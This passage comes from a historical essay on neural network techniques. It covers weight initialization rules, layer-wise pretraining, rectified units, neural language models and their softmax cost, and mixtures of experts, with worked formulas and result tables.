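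These results deserve some caution, partly because they come from the people who developed the method. Beck and colleagues compared xLSTM with the Llama 2 design of 2023, without later refinements such as splitting the network into specialized parts, and measured only how well the models predict text, not how well they perform tasks. The xLSTM they tested also consisted entirely of the parallel cells, which keep the gates and additive memory of the LSTM but not the feedback through the hidden layer that made the original fully recurrent. The results therefore don't bear on the efficiency gap measured between the older LSTM and the Transformer.

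More recent work has restored some of that feedback. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026) compares xLSTM with Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet, two other designs that need less computation than comparing every pair of tokens. Each group of eight layers in the xLSTM models contained six with parallel cells, one with the older kind of feedback and one with a Transformer's attention. xLSTM wrote correct programs more often in every training configuration and had a smaller lead on reasoning tests.

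Several of the ingredients are older than the LSTM. The rule for storing pairs in a table dates from the 1970s, and Schmidhuber published a network with this kind of memory in 1992. Pöppel and colleagues use a toy search problem, much like the tests of 1997, to show the difficulty with replacing stored values, and a workstation of that time could probably have run it. They show the shortage of storage through errors on rare words in a large collection of Wikipedia text. Those errors would have been much harder to find on the machines of 1997.

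## Initialization and layer-wise pretraining, 1998 to 2015

The LSTM preserves an error signal over many time steps, but a signal can fade just as badly through many layers. Before 2006, few people got good results from fully connected networks with more than two hidden layers. That year, Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto trained deeper ones by layer-wise pretraining, in which a network learns one layer at a time from unlabelled data before ordinary training begins. Their success brought many researchers back to neural networks. Within about five years, researchers found that on tasks with plenty of labelled examples, they could get most of the benefit of pretraining by drawing the random starting weights from the right range, a formula for which had been published in 1998.

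### Why the size of the starting weights matters

The starting weights have to be random, because units that start out identical receive identical corrections and never become different. How large they should be is less obvious. Consider a unit with n inputs whose sum is

s = Σ_i w_i · x_i

The program draws each weight independently, with mean zero and variance v, the average square of the weights. In the square of s, the cross terms w_i w_k x_i x_k are positive as often as negative, so they cancel on average. Only the squared terms remain:

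Var(s) = n · v · q

Here q is the average square of the inputs. The tanh curve is almost a straight line with slope 1 near zero, so for small sums the next layer receives inputs whose average square is n·v·q and multiplies it by n·v again. After L layers of equal width,

q_L = (n · v)^L · q_0

For ten layers of 1,000 units, inputs of typical size 1 and a curve that is exactly straight, this gives:

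| Weight variance v | Factor per layer, n·v | Average square after ten layers | Typical size of an output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.5 | about 0.001 | about 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 2 | 1,024 | 32 |

The typical starting weights in these three networks are 0.022, 0.032 and 0.045, which differ by at most 0.023. The output of a real tanh unit cannot reach 32 because it never exceeds 1. Larger weights instead push units onto the flat ends of the tanh curve, which weakens the error signal, as also happens in recurrent networks.

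The variance of the error signal scales in the same way as it passes backward. A unit that feeds m units in the layer above receives m weighted error signals from them, so each step back multiplies the variance by m·v.

In a network with two hidden layers, a factor of 0.5 only halves the typical output, and a higher learning rate can roughly make up for that. The effect grows exponentially with depth, so people who trained shallow networks had little reason to look for it. They did know that the starting weights mattered. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack trained the smallest network that can learn XOR, with two hidden units, under 114 combinations of learning rate, momentum and range of starting weights. Whether the network learned the task in the time allowed depended heavily on its starting weights. They thought this sensitivity had "gone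 unnoticed for several years".

### The rule of 1998

In *Efficient Backprop* (1998), Le Cun, Bottou and colleagues recommended initial weights with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit. The weight variance v is then 1/n, so the factor n·v is exactly 1. They also advised scaling the network's inputs to a variance of 1 and using the activation function f(s) = 1.7159 · tanh(2s/3), which turns sums with a variance of about 1 into outputs with a variance of about 1. Together, these steps keep the signal at about the same size from layer to layer.

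The advice grew out of a 1996 workshop talk called "The BackPropagation CookBook" and appeared in a volume of practical tips. Bottou had used the central idea before the talk, scaling starting weights by the square root of the number of inputs when he trained networks on speech.

Many programs instead drew each weight uniformly from the interval between −1/√n and 1/√n, which was a standard choice by 2010. Numbers spread uniformly between −a and a have an average square of a²/3, so the weights have a variance of 1/(3n) and each layer multiplies the signal's variance by 1/3. Ten layers then shrink the variance 59,049-fold and the typical signal 243-fold. A weight variance of 1/n requires an interval √3 times as wide. The narrower interval may have come from someone confusing its half-width with the standard deviation, though nobody seems to have documented its origin.

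### Training one layer at a time

Hinton's building block was the restricted Boltzmann machine, which has a layer of visible units v_i for the pixels and a layer of hidden units h_j for features. Every visible unit has a connection to every hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. Each unit is either 0 or 1, at random, with probabilities

P(h_j = 1 | v) = σ(c_j + Σ_i w_ij · v_i)  and  P(v_i = 1 | h) = σ(b_i + Σ_j w_ij · h_j)

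where σ is the logistic curve and b_i and c_j are adjustable constants. Because the same weights work in both directions, the machine can turn an image into features and features back into an image. The two rules together assign a probability to every combination of pixels and features:

P(v, h) = e^(−energy(v, h)) / Z

energy(v, h) = −Σ_i b_i v_i − Σ_j c_j h_j − Σ_i Σ_j v_i w_ij h_j

Z is the sum of e^(−energy) over all combinations, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights so that real images become more probable. No labels are necessary, and the slope has a simple form:

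∂ log P(v) / ∂w_ij = ⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_model

The angle brackets stand for how often pixel i and feature j are on together. In the data term, real images set the pixels, and in the model term, the machine runs freely. A program can compute the data term directly from the images. The model term is an average over all on-off combinations of pixels and features, and with 784 pixels and 500 features there are 2¹²⁸⁴ of them. The program can estimate this average by updating the two layers in turn until the machine settles, but that takes many rounds for each small change to the weights.

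Contrastive divergence, which Hinton had published in 2002, stops after very few rounds, often just one. The program computes features from a real image, reconstructs the image from them, computes the features of the reconstruction, and changes each weight by

Δw_ij = ε · (⟨v_i h_j⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_j⟩_reconstruction)

Suppose a machine with two pixels, one feature and all its weights at zero is trained on an image with the left pixel on and the right one off. The feature is on with probability 0.5, so the data term is 0.5 for the left pixel and 0 for the right. In the reconstruction, each pixel and the feature are on with probability 0.5, so both reconstruction terms are 0.25. With ε = 0.1, the left weight changes by +0.025 on average and the right weight by −0.025, so the feature starts to become a detector for this image. The change is not the exact slope, but it works well in practice and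 takes little compute.

A single restricted Boltzmann machine finds only simple features, so Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) stacked several in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. After training the first machine, they froze its weights, converted every training image into hidden activities, and trained a second machine on these activities as if they were images. They proved that each added layer can improve a lower bound on the probability the model gives to the data, if each machine is trained with the exact gradient and the layers are suitably initialized. They acknowledged that this guarantee does not hold for contrastive divergence, which only approximates the gradient.

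Their network for MNIST had hidden layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units and about 1.7 million weights. The top machine received the ten labels along with the features, so it learned which digit went with which features. Training each layer in turn took a few hours per layer on a 3 GHz Xeon processor and gave a test error of 2.49%. A slower procedure then adjusted all the layers together, which reduced the error to 1.25% and brought the total training time to about a week.

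| Method without built-in knowledge of images | Test error on MNIST |
|---|---|
| Deep belief network | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Plain network, layers of 500 and 300 units | 1.51% |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | 1.53% |

The network beat the support vector machine by 15 test digits out of 10,000, and convolutional networks had done better years before. The result was remarkable mainly because a network with three large hidden layers had learned at all and could also generate recognizable digits.

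Hinton and colleagues argued for learning from images before labels because images contain far more information. A label with ten possible values carries at most about 3.3 bits, so 60,000 labels supply at most about 200,000 bits, too few to determine 1.7 million weights.

The method also depended on the faster hardware of its time. At about ten operations per weight per image, the layer-by-layer stage took roughly 2 × 10¹³ operations, and the slower adjustment perhaps 30 times as many. At the speed of LeNet-5's training in 1998, the first stage would have taken about three weeks and the adjustment nearly two years.

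### A network that could not learn without it

Later that year, Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov made the strongest case for pretraining in *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (2006). They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. One of them compressed 784-pixel drawings of curves to six numbers, with five hidden layers before the six-unit layer and five after it.

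This network always output the average of the training images when it started from ordinary random weights, however long it was trained. With pretraining, it reconstructed the curves almost perfectly. Its average squared error was 1.44, compared with 7.64 for a simpler statistical method that also represented each image with six numbers. On MNIST classification, pretraining followed by ordinary backpropagation gave an error of 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for the best reported randomly initialized networks.

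Hinton and Salakhutdinov correctly observed that large starting weights led to poor solutions, while small ones left the early layers with tiny gradients. They concluded that gradient descent needs starting weights close to a good solution, and that finding such weights takes a different kind of algorithm. They also reported that deep autoencoders beat shallow ones with the same number of weights, but that the advantage disappeared as the number of weights grew.

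### What pretraining contributed

In *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks*, presented at the 2006 NIPS conference, Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues tested layer-wise pretraining on two tasks outside digit recognition. They trained networks with two hidden layers to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from its measurements, and to classify next month's return on a cotton futures contract from 13 averages of past returns.

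| Training | Abalone, squared error | Cotton, classification error |
|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 4.2 | 43.0% |
| Pretraining, binary input units | 4.47 | 45.0% |
| Pretraining, continuous input units | 4.19 | 35.8% |
| Pretraining with continuous units and some use of labels | 4.18 | 31.4% |

Pretraining helped considerably on the cotton data, though only when the input units suited the data, and did not help on the abalone data. Letting the labels influence pretraining improved the cotton results further, since patterns in past returns may have little to do with next month's return. The error on the cotton training examples also fell, from 45.2% to 27.5%, so Bengio and colleagues thought that pretraining mainly helped optimization by putting the weights near a good minimum. Simple autoencoders worked about as well as the restricted Boltzmann machines Hinton had used, so the benefit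 did not depend on using those machines.

Dumitru Erhan, Bengio and colleagues came to a different view in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?* (2010). If pretraining only made optimization easier, pretrained networks should fit their training examples better. On digits, they instead did better on new examples at the same training error, and pretraining made networks with small layers worse. Both results suggest that pretraining acts as a regularizer, meaning that it restricts what the network can learn. But an ordinary regularizer stops mattering when data are unlimited, and the advantage of pretraining persisted with an endless supply of generated examples. Erhan and colleagues concluded that the initial weights from pretraining steer the network towards one family of solutions, and that later data do not reverse this.

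Convolutional networks gained less from pretraining. A slide from one of Hinton's tutorials, *Unsupervised “pre-training” also helps for models that have more data*, gives results from Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues, who trained such networks on MNIST with 600,000 extra distorted digits. The error was 0.49% with backpropagation alone and 0.39% with pretraining, a difference of ten test digits. The lower error rate was a record at the time.

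### The rule of 2010

If much of the benefit of pretraining came from the starting weights, the next question was what was wrong with the usual ones. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, trained ordinary networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units and recorded the outputs and error signals in every layer during training.

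With the logistic curve, the top hidden layer's outputs fell to zero almost at once. Glorot and Bengio suggested that this happens because an untrained network's features are useless for telling the classes apart, so training first reduces their effect on the output by pushing the top layer's outputs towards zero. A tanh unit is at the steepest point of its curve when its output is zero, so the error signal passes through easily, but a logistic unit is at the flat end of its curve and passes almost no signal to the layers below. A network with four hidden layers recovered after about 100 rounds of training, and one with five never did.

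For symmetric curves such as tanh, they derived a better start from the variance calculation. Keeping the outputs at the same size on the way forward and the error signals at the same size on the way back requires

n_in · v = 1  and  n_out · v = 1

where n_in is the number of units in the layer below and n_out the number in the layer above. No value of v satisfies both unless the layers are equally wide, so Glorot and Bengio took a compromise:

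v = 2 / (n_in + n_out)

Between layers of 784 and 500 units, the weight variance v is 0.00156. The forward factor is 1.22 and the backward factor is 0.78, both fairly close to 1. If a program draws the weights uniformly, the interval must run from −√6/√(n_in + n_out) to √6/√(n_in + n_out) to give this variance.

When layers have equal width, the formula reduces to v = 1/n, the rule from 1998. The new elements were attention to the backward signal, the correct interval, and evidence that the choice mattered.

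Their measurements also showed that the slopes of the weights start out about the same size in every layer, contrary to a common picture of the vanishing gradient. With a factor of 1/3 per layer, the lowest layers receive the weakest error signals and the highest layers receive the weakest inputs. The slope for a weight is the product of the two, so the effects cancel, and the whole network learns slowly rather than just the early layers. As training continued, the slopes came to differ in size between layers, especially under the old rule.

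Glorot and Bengio compared the two rules on four sets of images. Shapeset contains pictures of one or two overlapping shapes, and a program can generate as many as needed. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, and the last set contains tiny grey versions of ImageNet pictures. The table gives test errors for five hidden layers. Softsign, s/(1 + |s|), is a curve like tanh that flattens more gradually.

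| Curve and starting rule | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Small ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, old rule | 82.6% | 2.21% | 57.3% | 70.7% |
| Tanh, old rule | 27.2% | 1.76% | 55.9% | 70.6% |
| Tanh, new rule | 15.6% | 1.64% | 52.9% | 68.6% |
| Softsign, old rule | 16.3% | 1.64% | 55.8% | 69.1% |
| Softsign, new rule | 16.1% | 1.72% | 53.8% | 68.1% |

On Shapeset, the new initialization rule cut the tanh network's errors by more than two-fifths. On MNIST, it led to 12 fewer errors on 10,000 digits. Using a gentler activation function helped almost as much as the new rule on Shapeset. Methods that set a separate learning rate for each weight also helped, but less than the new rule. Glorot and Bengio found that good initialization closed much of the gap between plain and pretrained networks. In 2010 another group used no pretraining at all and ran plain backpropagation on graphics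 processors.

### Rectified units and momentum

The next change was to the curve itself. A rectified linear unit computes

f(s) = max(0, s)

A rectified linear unit has a slope of 1 when its summed input is positive and 0 when it is negative, so an active unit passes the error signal back at full strength. Ten layers of logistic units, whose slopes are at most 0.25, weaken the signal at least a million-fold, ignoring the effect of the weights. Rectified units were not new in 2010, but most researchers had avoided them, partly because the curve has a kink at zero and inactive units pass back no signal.

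In 2011 Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that, on purely supervised tasks with large labelled datasets, deep networks of rectified units reached their best performance without pretraining. Pretraining still helped when labels were scarce and unlabelled examples were plentiful. A year later, AlexNet used rectified units without pretraining.

The deep autoencoders lasted a little longer as an argument for pretraining. James Martens trained them from a random start in 2010 with an elaborate method that uses information about the curvature of the error. Sutskever, Martens and colleagues then showed in *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013) that much simpler tools were enough. Momentum adds up past steps instead of following only the latest slope:

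u ← μ · u − η · ∂E/∂w  and  w ← w + u

With a momentum coefficient of μ = 0.99, a slope that keeps the same sign builds up to a step 100 times the usual size, while slopes that alternate in sign largely cancel. Ordinary gradient descent came close to Martens's results when it started from suitable random weights and momentum rose gradually during training. A poor start spoiled training even with momentum, and a good start without momentum gave much worse results. Networks that had seemed to need a new kind of algorithm in 2006 could therefore be trained by gradient descent with better initial weights and momentum.

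### A factor of two for rectified units

Rectified units break the assumption behind the rules of 1998 and 2010, because they set about half of all sums to zero. If s is symmetric around zero with variance V, the average square of the output is V/2. The factor per layer becomes n·v/2, and keeping it at 1 requires

v = 2 / n_in

With v = 1/n instead, each layer halves the average square, so ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth of its original value and thirty layers to about a billionth. After thirty layers, the typical signal is about 0.00003 of its original size.

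Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft Research published this rule in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015). In a convolutional network, n_in is the number of pixels in the window times the number of feature maps in the layer below. A 22-layer network learned with either initialization, but sooner with the new rule. A 30-layer network made no progress with Glorot and Bengio's initialization. The new rule made it trainable, but it was still less accurate than a shallower network.

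Others had found the same correction through experience. In a public discussion that Chintala (2014) started in December, two months before He's paper, Sander Dieleman said that multiplying the standard deviation by √2 helped very deep rectified networks start training, and he gave the same reason. Andrew Saxe replied with a formula from his own theoretical work that included the same √2. Alec Radford added that he had just trained a 16-layer network from random initial weights. He recalled that the network's designers couldn't train more than 11 layers that way.

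Soumith Chintala, a developer of the Torch software library, had opened the discussion with a result on AlexNet. A published version of the network initialized all its weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 and took 90 passes through the data to train. Chintala retrained it with what he took to be the 1998 rule, by then sixteen years old, and reached the same error in 50 passes, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.8.

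Dieleman then read the code and noticed that a factor of √3 was missing, so Torch had been using the narrow interval all along. Chintala replied that the developers knew about the bug and had kept it because it worked slightly better in practice. For a layer with about 3,300 inputs, Torch's interval gives a standard deviation of 0.01 anyway, so the gain probably came from the early layers, which have far fewer inputs. Nobody in the discussion could explain why the bug helped.

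### Why the fix took so long

Layer-wise pretraining revived interest in deep networks, but it proved largely unnecessary for supervised tasks with enough labeled data. A simple formula for scaling the initial weights provided much of the same benefit. Pretraining arguably deserves some credit for that formula, because Glorot and Bengio found the fault in ordinary training by asking why pretrained networks did so much better.

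Researchers arguably missed a fix that needed little computing power. The variance calculation takes a few lines of algebra, and Hochreiter had applied similar reasoning to time steps in 1991. Anyone with a workstation in 1998 could have built a ten-layer network, passed a few hundred images through it and seen the signal fade, all in a few minutes. In *Successfully and Efficiently Training Deep Multi-layer Perceptrons with Logistic Activation Function*, Yilmaz and Poli later trained even logistic networks with 10 and 15 hidden layers by standard backpropagation, by giving the starting weights a suitable negative mean.

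Researchers rarely published failures, which may be part of the reason nobody looked. Bengio and colleagues noted that deep networks had generally done no better than shallow ones, and often worse, and that little had been published about this because the result was negative. A student whose five-layer network failed in 1999 would probably have blamed the depth and gone back to one hidden layer.

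But correcting the starting weights would have helped little on the problems of the time. A researcher who did so in 1998 with a five-layer network on MNIST might have classified about a dozen more digits correctly, roughly the difference that chance could produce, and the network would still have done worse than LeNet-5. Glorot and Bengio found the large gain on Shapeset, where they chose their learning rates after five million updates of ten images each. For a network with five million weights, that many updates take about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations, or four years at the speed of LeNet-5's training. A researcher with a reason to try a similar experiment could have cut the time to weeks by using narrower layers and shorter runs.

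The history of the factor of two also suggests that people adopted this correction only once they needed it. They could have derived it as soon as they had rectified units, but nobody cared much while networks had eight layers. Networks with 16 to 22 layers appeared in 2014, and within months several people were using the correction.

On balance, limited computing power was the main reason finding the fault seemed unimportant, though it did not prevent anyone from finding it. The 1998 rule was correct, available and took little computation to test, but showing that deep networks were worth the trouble required larger datasets and long training runs.

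### Practice since 2015

Later methods made training less sensitive to the initial weights. Batch normalization, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, measures the mean and variance of each unit's summed input over a small batch of examples and rescales the sums accordingly. It does this throughout training, whereas initialization rules control the scale of the sums only at the first step.

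Skip connections let networks grow past 100 layers by the end of the same year, but they can also make the signal's variance grow with depth. If a layer's contribution has the same variance as its input and is independent of it, their sum has twice the variance, and 50 such layers would multiply the variance by about 10¹⁵. Designers therefore normalize the signal, start each layer's contribution at a small value, or do both. OpenAI, for example, divided certain starting weights in its language model GPT-2 by the square root of the number of contributions added.

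Saxe's theory led to orthogonal starting weights, which preserve the length of every signal exactly rather than only on average. Saxe said in 2014 that the overall scale often mattered more than the orthogonality. More recent rules for very wide networks set each layer's starting variance and learning rate together, so that a learning rate chosen on a small network also works for a much larger one.

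The old formulas are still in everyday use. Rubix ML, a small software library, offers the 1998 rule as an option named *Le Cun*, which its documentation calls "a good default choice". PyTorch, the successor to Torch, still draws the weights of its fully connected layers from the narrow interval without the √3 by default.

Layer-wise training has almost disappeared, but Hinton's argument about unlabelled data has held up better. Developers now train all the layers of a language model at once, first on huge amounts of unlabelled text and then on much smaller sets of examples prepared by people.

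## Neural language models and mixtures of experts, ideas used widely only decades later

A network can learn to predict the next word without labelled examples, because the text already contains the answers. Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal trained such networks from 2000, and its largest reported run took three weeks on 40 processors. Computing power therefore limited the original experiment as well as the later use of the idea. Mixtures of experts, which divide a task among several small networks, date from 1991. They ran easily on the machines of the time, but their main advantage appears only in very large models.

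### Word vectors instead of tables

The standard language models of the 1990s were tables of counts. A trigram model estimates the probability of a word from how often it followed the previous two words in the training text, and falls back on shorter contexts when it has no count. Longer contexts quickly become infeasible, since a full table for ten-word sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 words would have 10⁵⁰ entries. The tables also treat all words as unrelated, so seeing a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom doesn't help the model predict one about a dog running in a room.

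Bengio, Ducharme and Vincent (2000), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, replaced the table with a network that represents each word by a vector, a list of 30 to 100 numbers. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) extended the work in a journal paper with the same title. The network joins the vectors of the previous words end to end into one long list x and computes

y = b + W·x + U·tanh(d + H·x)

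P(next word is i) = e^(y_i) / Σ_j e^(y_j)

H and U are the weights into and out of a hidden layer, and b and d are adjustable constants. W contains the weights for direct connections from the vectors to the output, which some versions left out. The list y contains one score for every word in the vocabulary. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Backpropagation adjusts the word vectors along with the other weights. Words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors, which lead to similar predictions, so what the network learns from a sentence about a cat also helps it predict words in a similar sentence about a dog. In a test from 2000, a network with fixed vectors computed beforehand from word counts had a perplexity of 346, barely better than the trigram model's 348. When training could also change the vectors, the perplexity fell to 265.

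The parts of the neural language model had precedents. In 1986 Hinton had trained vectors to represent symbols, and in 1996 Schmidhuber had used a network to predict the next character of a text. Wei Xu and Alex Rudnicky independently proposed neural language models in 2000, but their networks had no hidden units and took only one word as input.

### The gains, and an experiment cut short

Bengio's group used three collections of text: the Brown corpus of varied English prose, the French proceedings of the Canadian parliament (Hansard), and Associated Press news.

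| Text and year of paper | Training words | Best table-based model | Network mixed with trigram | Reduction in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown, 2000 | 0.8 million | 348 | 258 | 26% |
| Hansard, 2000 | 32 million | 54.1 | 44.8 | 17% |
| Brown, 2003 | 0.8 million | 312 | 252 | 19% |
| AP News, 2003 | 14 million | 117 | 109 | 7% |

The 2003 comparisons are fairer because they include the best table-based methods available, while the 2000 paper compared the network only with a smoothed trigram model. The figures for the networks also come from averaging two models' predictions. On its own, the best network of 2003 had a perplexity of 276 on Brown, 12% below that of the best table-based method.

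The small gain on AP News is hard to interpret. Tables of counts improve with more text, so the network's lead may really have shrunk. But Bengio and colleagues made only five passes through the news data and saw no sign of overfitting, whereas training on Brown took 10 to 20 passes to settle. In 2000 they had already noted that their networks "still under-fit" the larger collections, so longer training or larger networks would probably have helped. They also couldn't explore designs on AP News, where a good design would have mattered most, and reported only one version of the network there, compared with ten on Brown.

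### Why the softmax took nearly all the time

The AP News network had a vocabulary of 17,964 words and 60 hidden units, and it took in five previous words with 100 numbers each. One prediction requires roughly the following work:

| Part of the network | Calculation | Multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up the word vectors | 5 × 100 | 500 |
| Hidden layer | 60 × (500 + 1) | 30,060 |
| Scores for all words | 17,964 × (500 + 60 + 1) | 10,077,804 |

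The output layer accounts for 99.7% of the total work. Leaving out the direct connections would have cut the work to about a ninth, but the output layer would still have taken 97% of what remained.

The cause is the sum in the softmax. If a vocabulary has only three words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first word has a probability of e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.67. Computing that one probability requires all three scores, and a real vocabulary requires thousands. A trigram model avoids the problem because the program makes the probabilities add up to 1 when it builds the table, so a prediction needs only a few look-ups.

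Five passes through 14 million words took about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations, counting six per multiply-add as before. This was about 1,700 times the compute used to train LeNet-5, and about 20 times the 2010 level of the long-run trend in training compute. Training would have taken more than two years on one of the group's 1.2 GHz processors.

The group made the run feasible by dividing the vocabulary among the processors. Each processor computed the scores for its own block of words, and they exchanged only the sum for the softmax and the error signals for the lower layers. Communication took just a fifteenth of the time. But the method required a cluster with a fast network, and few groups would have had one for a single experiment.

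### Cheaper ways to choose a word

The first shortcut appeared in the 2000 paper. A trigram model picks a short list of likely next words, the network divides the probability among those, and the trigram model supplies the probabilities of the rest. Another shortcut, importance sampling, estimates the effect of the sum on the weights from a small random sample of words. In 2003, Bengio and Jean-Sébastien Senécal reported that it gave a 100-fold speed-up on a variant of the network.

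Giving the vocabulary a structure also saves computation, because the network can first choose a class of words and then a word within that class. If 17,964 words fall into 134 classes of about 134 words, it needs about 268 scores instead of 17,964. Frederic Morin and Bengio went further in 2005 with a binary tree, in which a series of yes-or-no choices leads to each word. As *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) explains, the computation then grows with log₂ of the vocabulary size, which is about 14 choices for 17,964 words.

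Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh used another method in *A Fast and Simple Algorithm for Training Neural Probabilistic Language Models* (2012). Their network learns to tell the real next word from a few randomly drawn ones, so training never needs the full sum. *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation* (2014) points out that sampling methods speed up only training, while trees can also speed up the finished model.

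The shortcuts reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Strategies for Training Large Vocabulary Neural Language Models* (2015) still describes the computational burden as high even for graphics processors, and gives typical settings of 100,000 words, 1,024 numbers per word and 500 examples at a time. At those settings, computing the scores takes about 51 billion multiply-adds per step. The softmax eventually became a small part of the total computation because the layers beneath it grew and vocabularies came to be made of word pieces. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the output layer holds about 2% of the weights.

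Word vectors came into wide use in 2013 with Google's word2vec, which dropped the hidden layer, used similar shortcuts for the output and trained on up to 30 billion words. Full neural language models followed in speech recognition and translation over the next few years. Sun and Iyyer (2021) enlarged the 2003 design on modern hardware and found that it did much better than expected, showing potential that no one could have measured in 2003. It beat a basic Transformer when the context was short, but its fixed window still made long-range dependencies difficult.

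### How a mixture of experts works

A single network that learns several different tasks can suffer from interference, because a weight change that helps with one task may harm another. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, divided the work among several small networks, the experts, and added a gating network that decides how much each expert counts for a given input. The gate produces a score s_i for every expert and converts the scores to shares with a softmax:

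p_i = e^(s_i) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

The obvious way to train the system is to blend the experts' outputs o_i and compare the blend with the desired output d:

E = (d − Σ_i p_i · o_i)²

This doesn't produce specialists. If the right answer is 1, two experts with equal shares can output 0 and 2 and have an error of zero, although both are wrong. Jacobs and colleagues therefore judged each expert separately:

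E = Σ_i p_i · (d − o_i)²

The same two experts now have an error of 1, and each has to get the answer right on its own. In practice another version worked better:

E = −log Σ_i p_i · e^(−½(d − o_i)²)

The third formula's advantage is easiest to see early in training. If two experts have equal shares, and one is off by 1 and the other by 3, the second formula gives the worse expert a correction three times as large as the better one's. The third gives the better expert a correction about 18 times as large as the worse one's, so the better expert soon specializes in that kind of input.

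Jacobs and colleagues tested the system on a tiny task, distinguishing four vowels spoken by 75 people from two numbers per vowel. Each expert could draw only a straight boundary. A mixture of four experts needed 1,124 passes through the data and one of eight needed 1,083, while ordinary networks with similar numbers of weights needed 2,209 and 2,435. All four classified 90% of the test vowels correctly, so the compute-equivalent gain was roughly twofold. The researchers did not use momentum or other ways to speed up training on either kind of network, and doing so might have changed the gap.

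Jacobs and Hinton had already presented the general scheme of several experts and a gate at a summer school in 1988. In 1989, John Hampshire and Alex Waibel described a gated system for tasks that somebody had divided up in advance. A system that Jacobs and others described in 1990 learned the division itself, but it needed extra penalty terms to make the experts compete. The 1991 paper replaced those terms with a change to the error formula.

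### Why using only a few experts pays in large models

In all the vowel runs, only two or three experts ended up with a noticeable share. The others still used computation, because the program ran every expert before multiplying its output by its share, even if that share was close to zero. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022) make this point about this kind of gate in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning*. *Mixture-of-Experts in Remote Sensing* (2026) likewise describes classical mixtures in general as models that ran all their experts on small or medium-sized tasks.

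A sparse gate keeps only the k largest shares and skips the other experts:

y = Σ p_i · E_i(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert i. With n experts of P weights each, the model stores n·P weights but uses only k·P for one input. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues placed such a layer between two LSTM layers. Each expert had about a million weights, and the model used four of them for each word. Going from 4 to 4,096 experts increased the stored weights to about four billion and cut perplexity by 24%, while the arithmetic per word stayed about the same.

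Skipping experts would have saved almost no computation in 1991, when an expert had only a handful of weights. More importantly, additional weights are useful only if there is enough data to train them. Each expert sees a fraction of the examples, and a few dozen speakers could not have provided enough data for a thousand experts. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that more recent work also had too little data, since it used image collections of at most 600,000 examples. Text provided enough because every word is a training example.

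Mixtures of experts face obstacles on modern hardware that they hardly faced on a 1991 workstation. Graphics processors are efficient when they apply the same weights to many examples at once. If each example in a batch of b uses k of the n experts, each expert gets about k·b/n examples. With a batch of 1,024 and four of 4,096 experts active, each expert gets about one example, and the machine spends its time loading weights. The experts also have to do enough arithmetic to justify the time spent sending data to them over a network. Shazeer and colleagues combined the batches of many processors and used experts with thousands of hidden units, so the method needed a large cluster to become efficient.

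They also had to keep the gate from always choosing the same experts. An expert that is chosen often gets more training, improves, and is then chosen even more often. The 1991 system could leave most of its experts idle without much loss, but in a large cluster idle experts mean idle processors, so they added a penalty for uneven use.

Adoption was slow even after this success. In 2013, David Eigen, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and Ilya Sutskever had put mixtures inside a deep network, but it still ran every expert. Fedus and colleagues recall that after 2017 most researchers concentrated on the Transformer instead. Google's GShard (2020) and Switch Transformer (2021) then replaced some of the Transformer's layers with experts, and Switch Transformer trained four to seven times as fast as a comparable dense model. *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) credits the combination of sparse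 gates and large-scale distributed computing with making the method practical.

Large open models widely adopted mixtures of experts from about 2024. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026), a survey of releases from early 2026, describes Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights and uses 32 billion for each token, and GLM-5, which uses 40 billion out of 744 billion. Two models with about three billion weights, small enough for a laptop, kept the ordinary dense design. Developers of such small models have less to gain from a mixture, because all its weights have to fit in memory even if most are idle.

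### Other ideas with long delays

The dates of wide use in the table are judgements and could shift by several years.

| Idea | Published | Wide use | What changed in between | Lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural language model | 2000 | 2013–2018 | Graphics processors, more text, cheaper output layers | Clear |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2020–2024 | Sparse gates, huge text collections, large clusters | Clear |
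| REINFORCE | 1992 | about 2016 | Fast simulators, deep networks, later pretrained language models | Clear, but current methods alter the rule |
| Network pruning | 1990 | from about 2015 | Networks too large for phones | Clear |
| Model compression | 2006 | from about 2015 | Accurate models too expensive to run | Disputed |
| Fast weights | 1991 | about 2025 | Long inputs made attention expensive | Disputed |

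REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, trains a network by trial and error. The network picks an action at random according to its own probabilities, receives a reward R, and changes each weight by

Δw = η · R · ∂ log P(action) / ∂w

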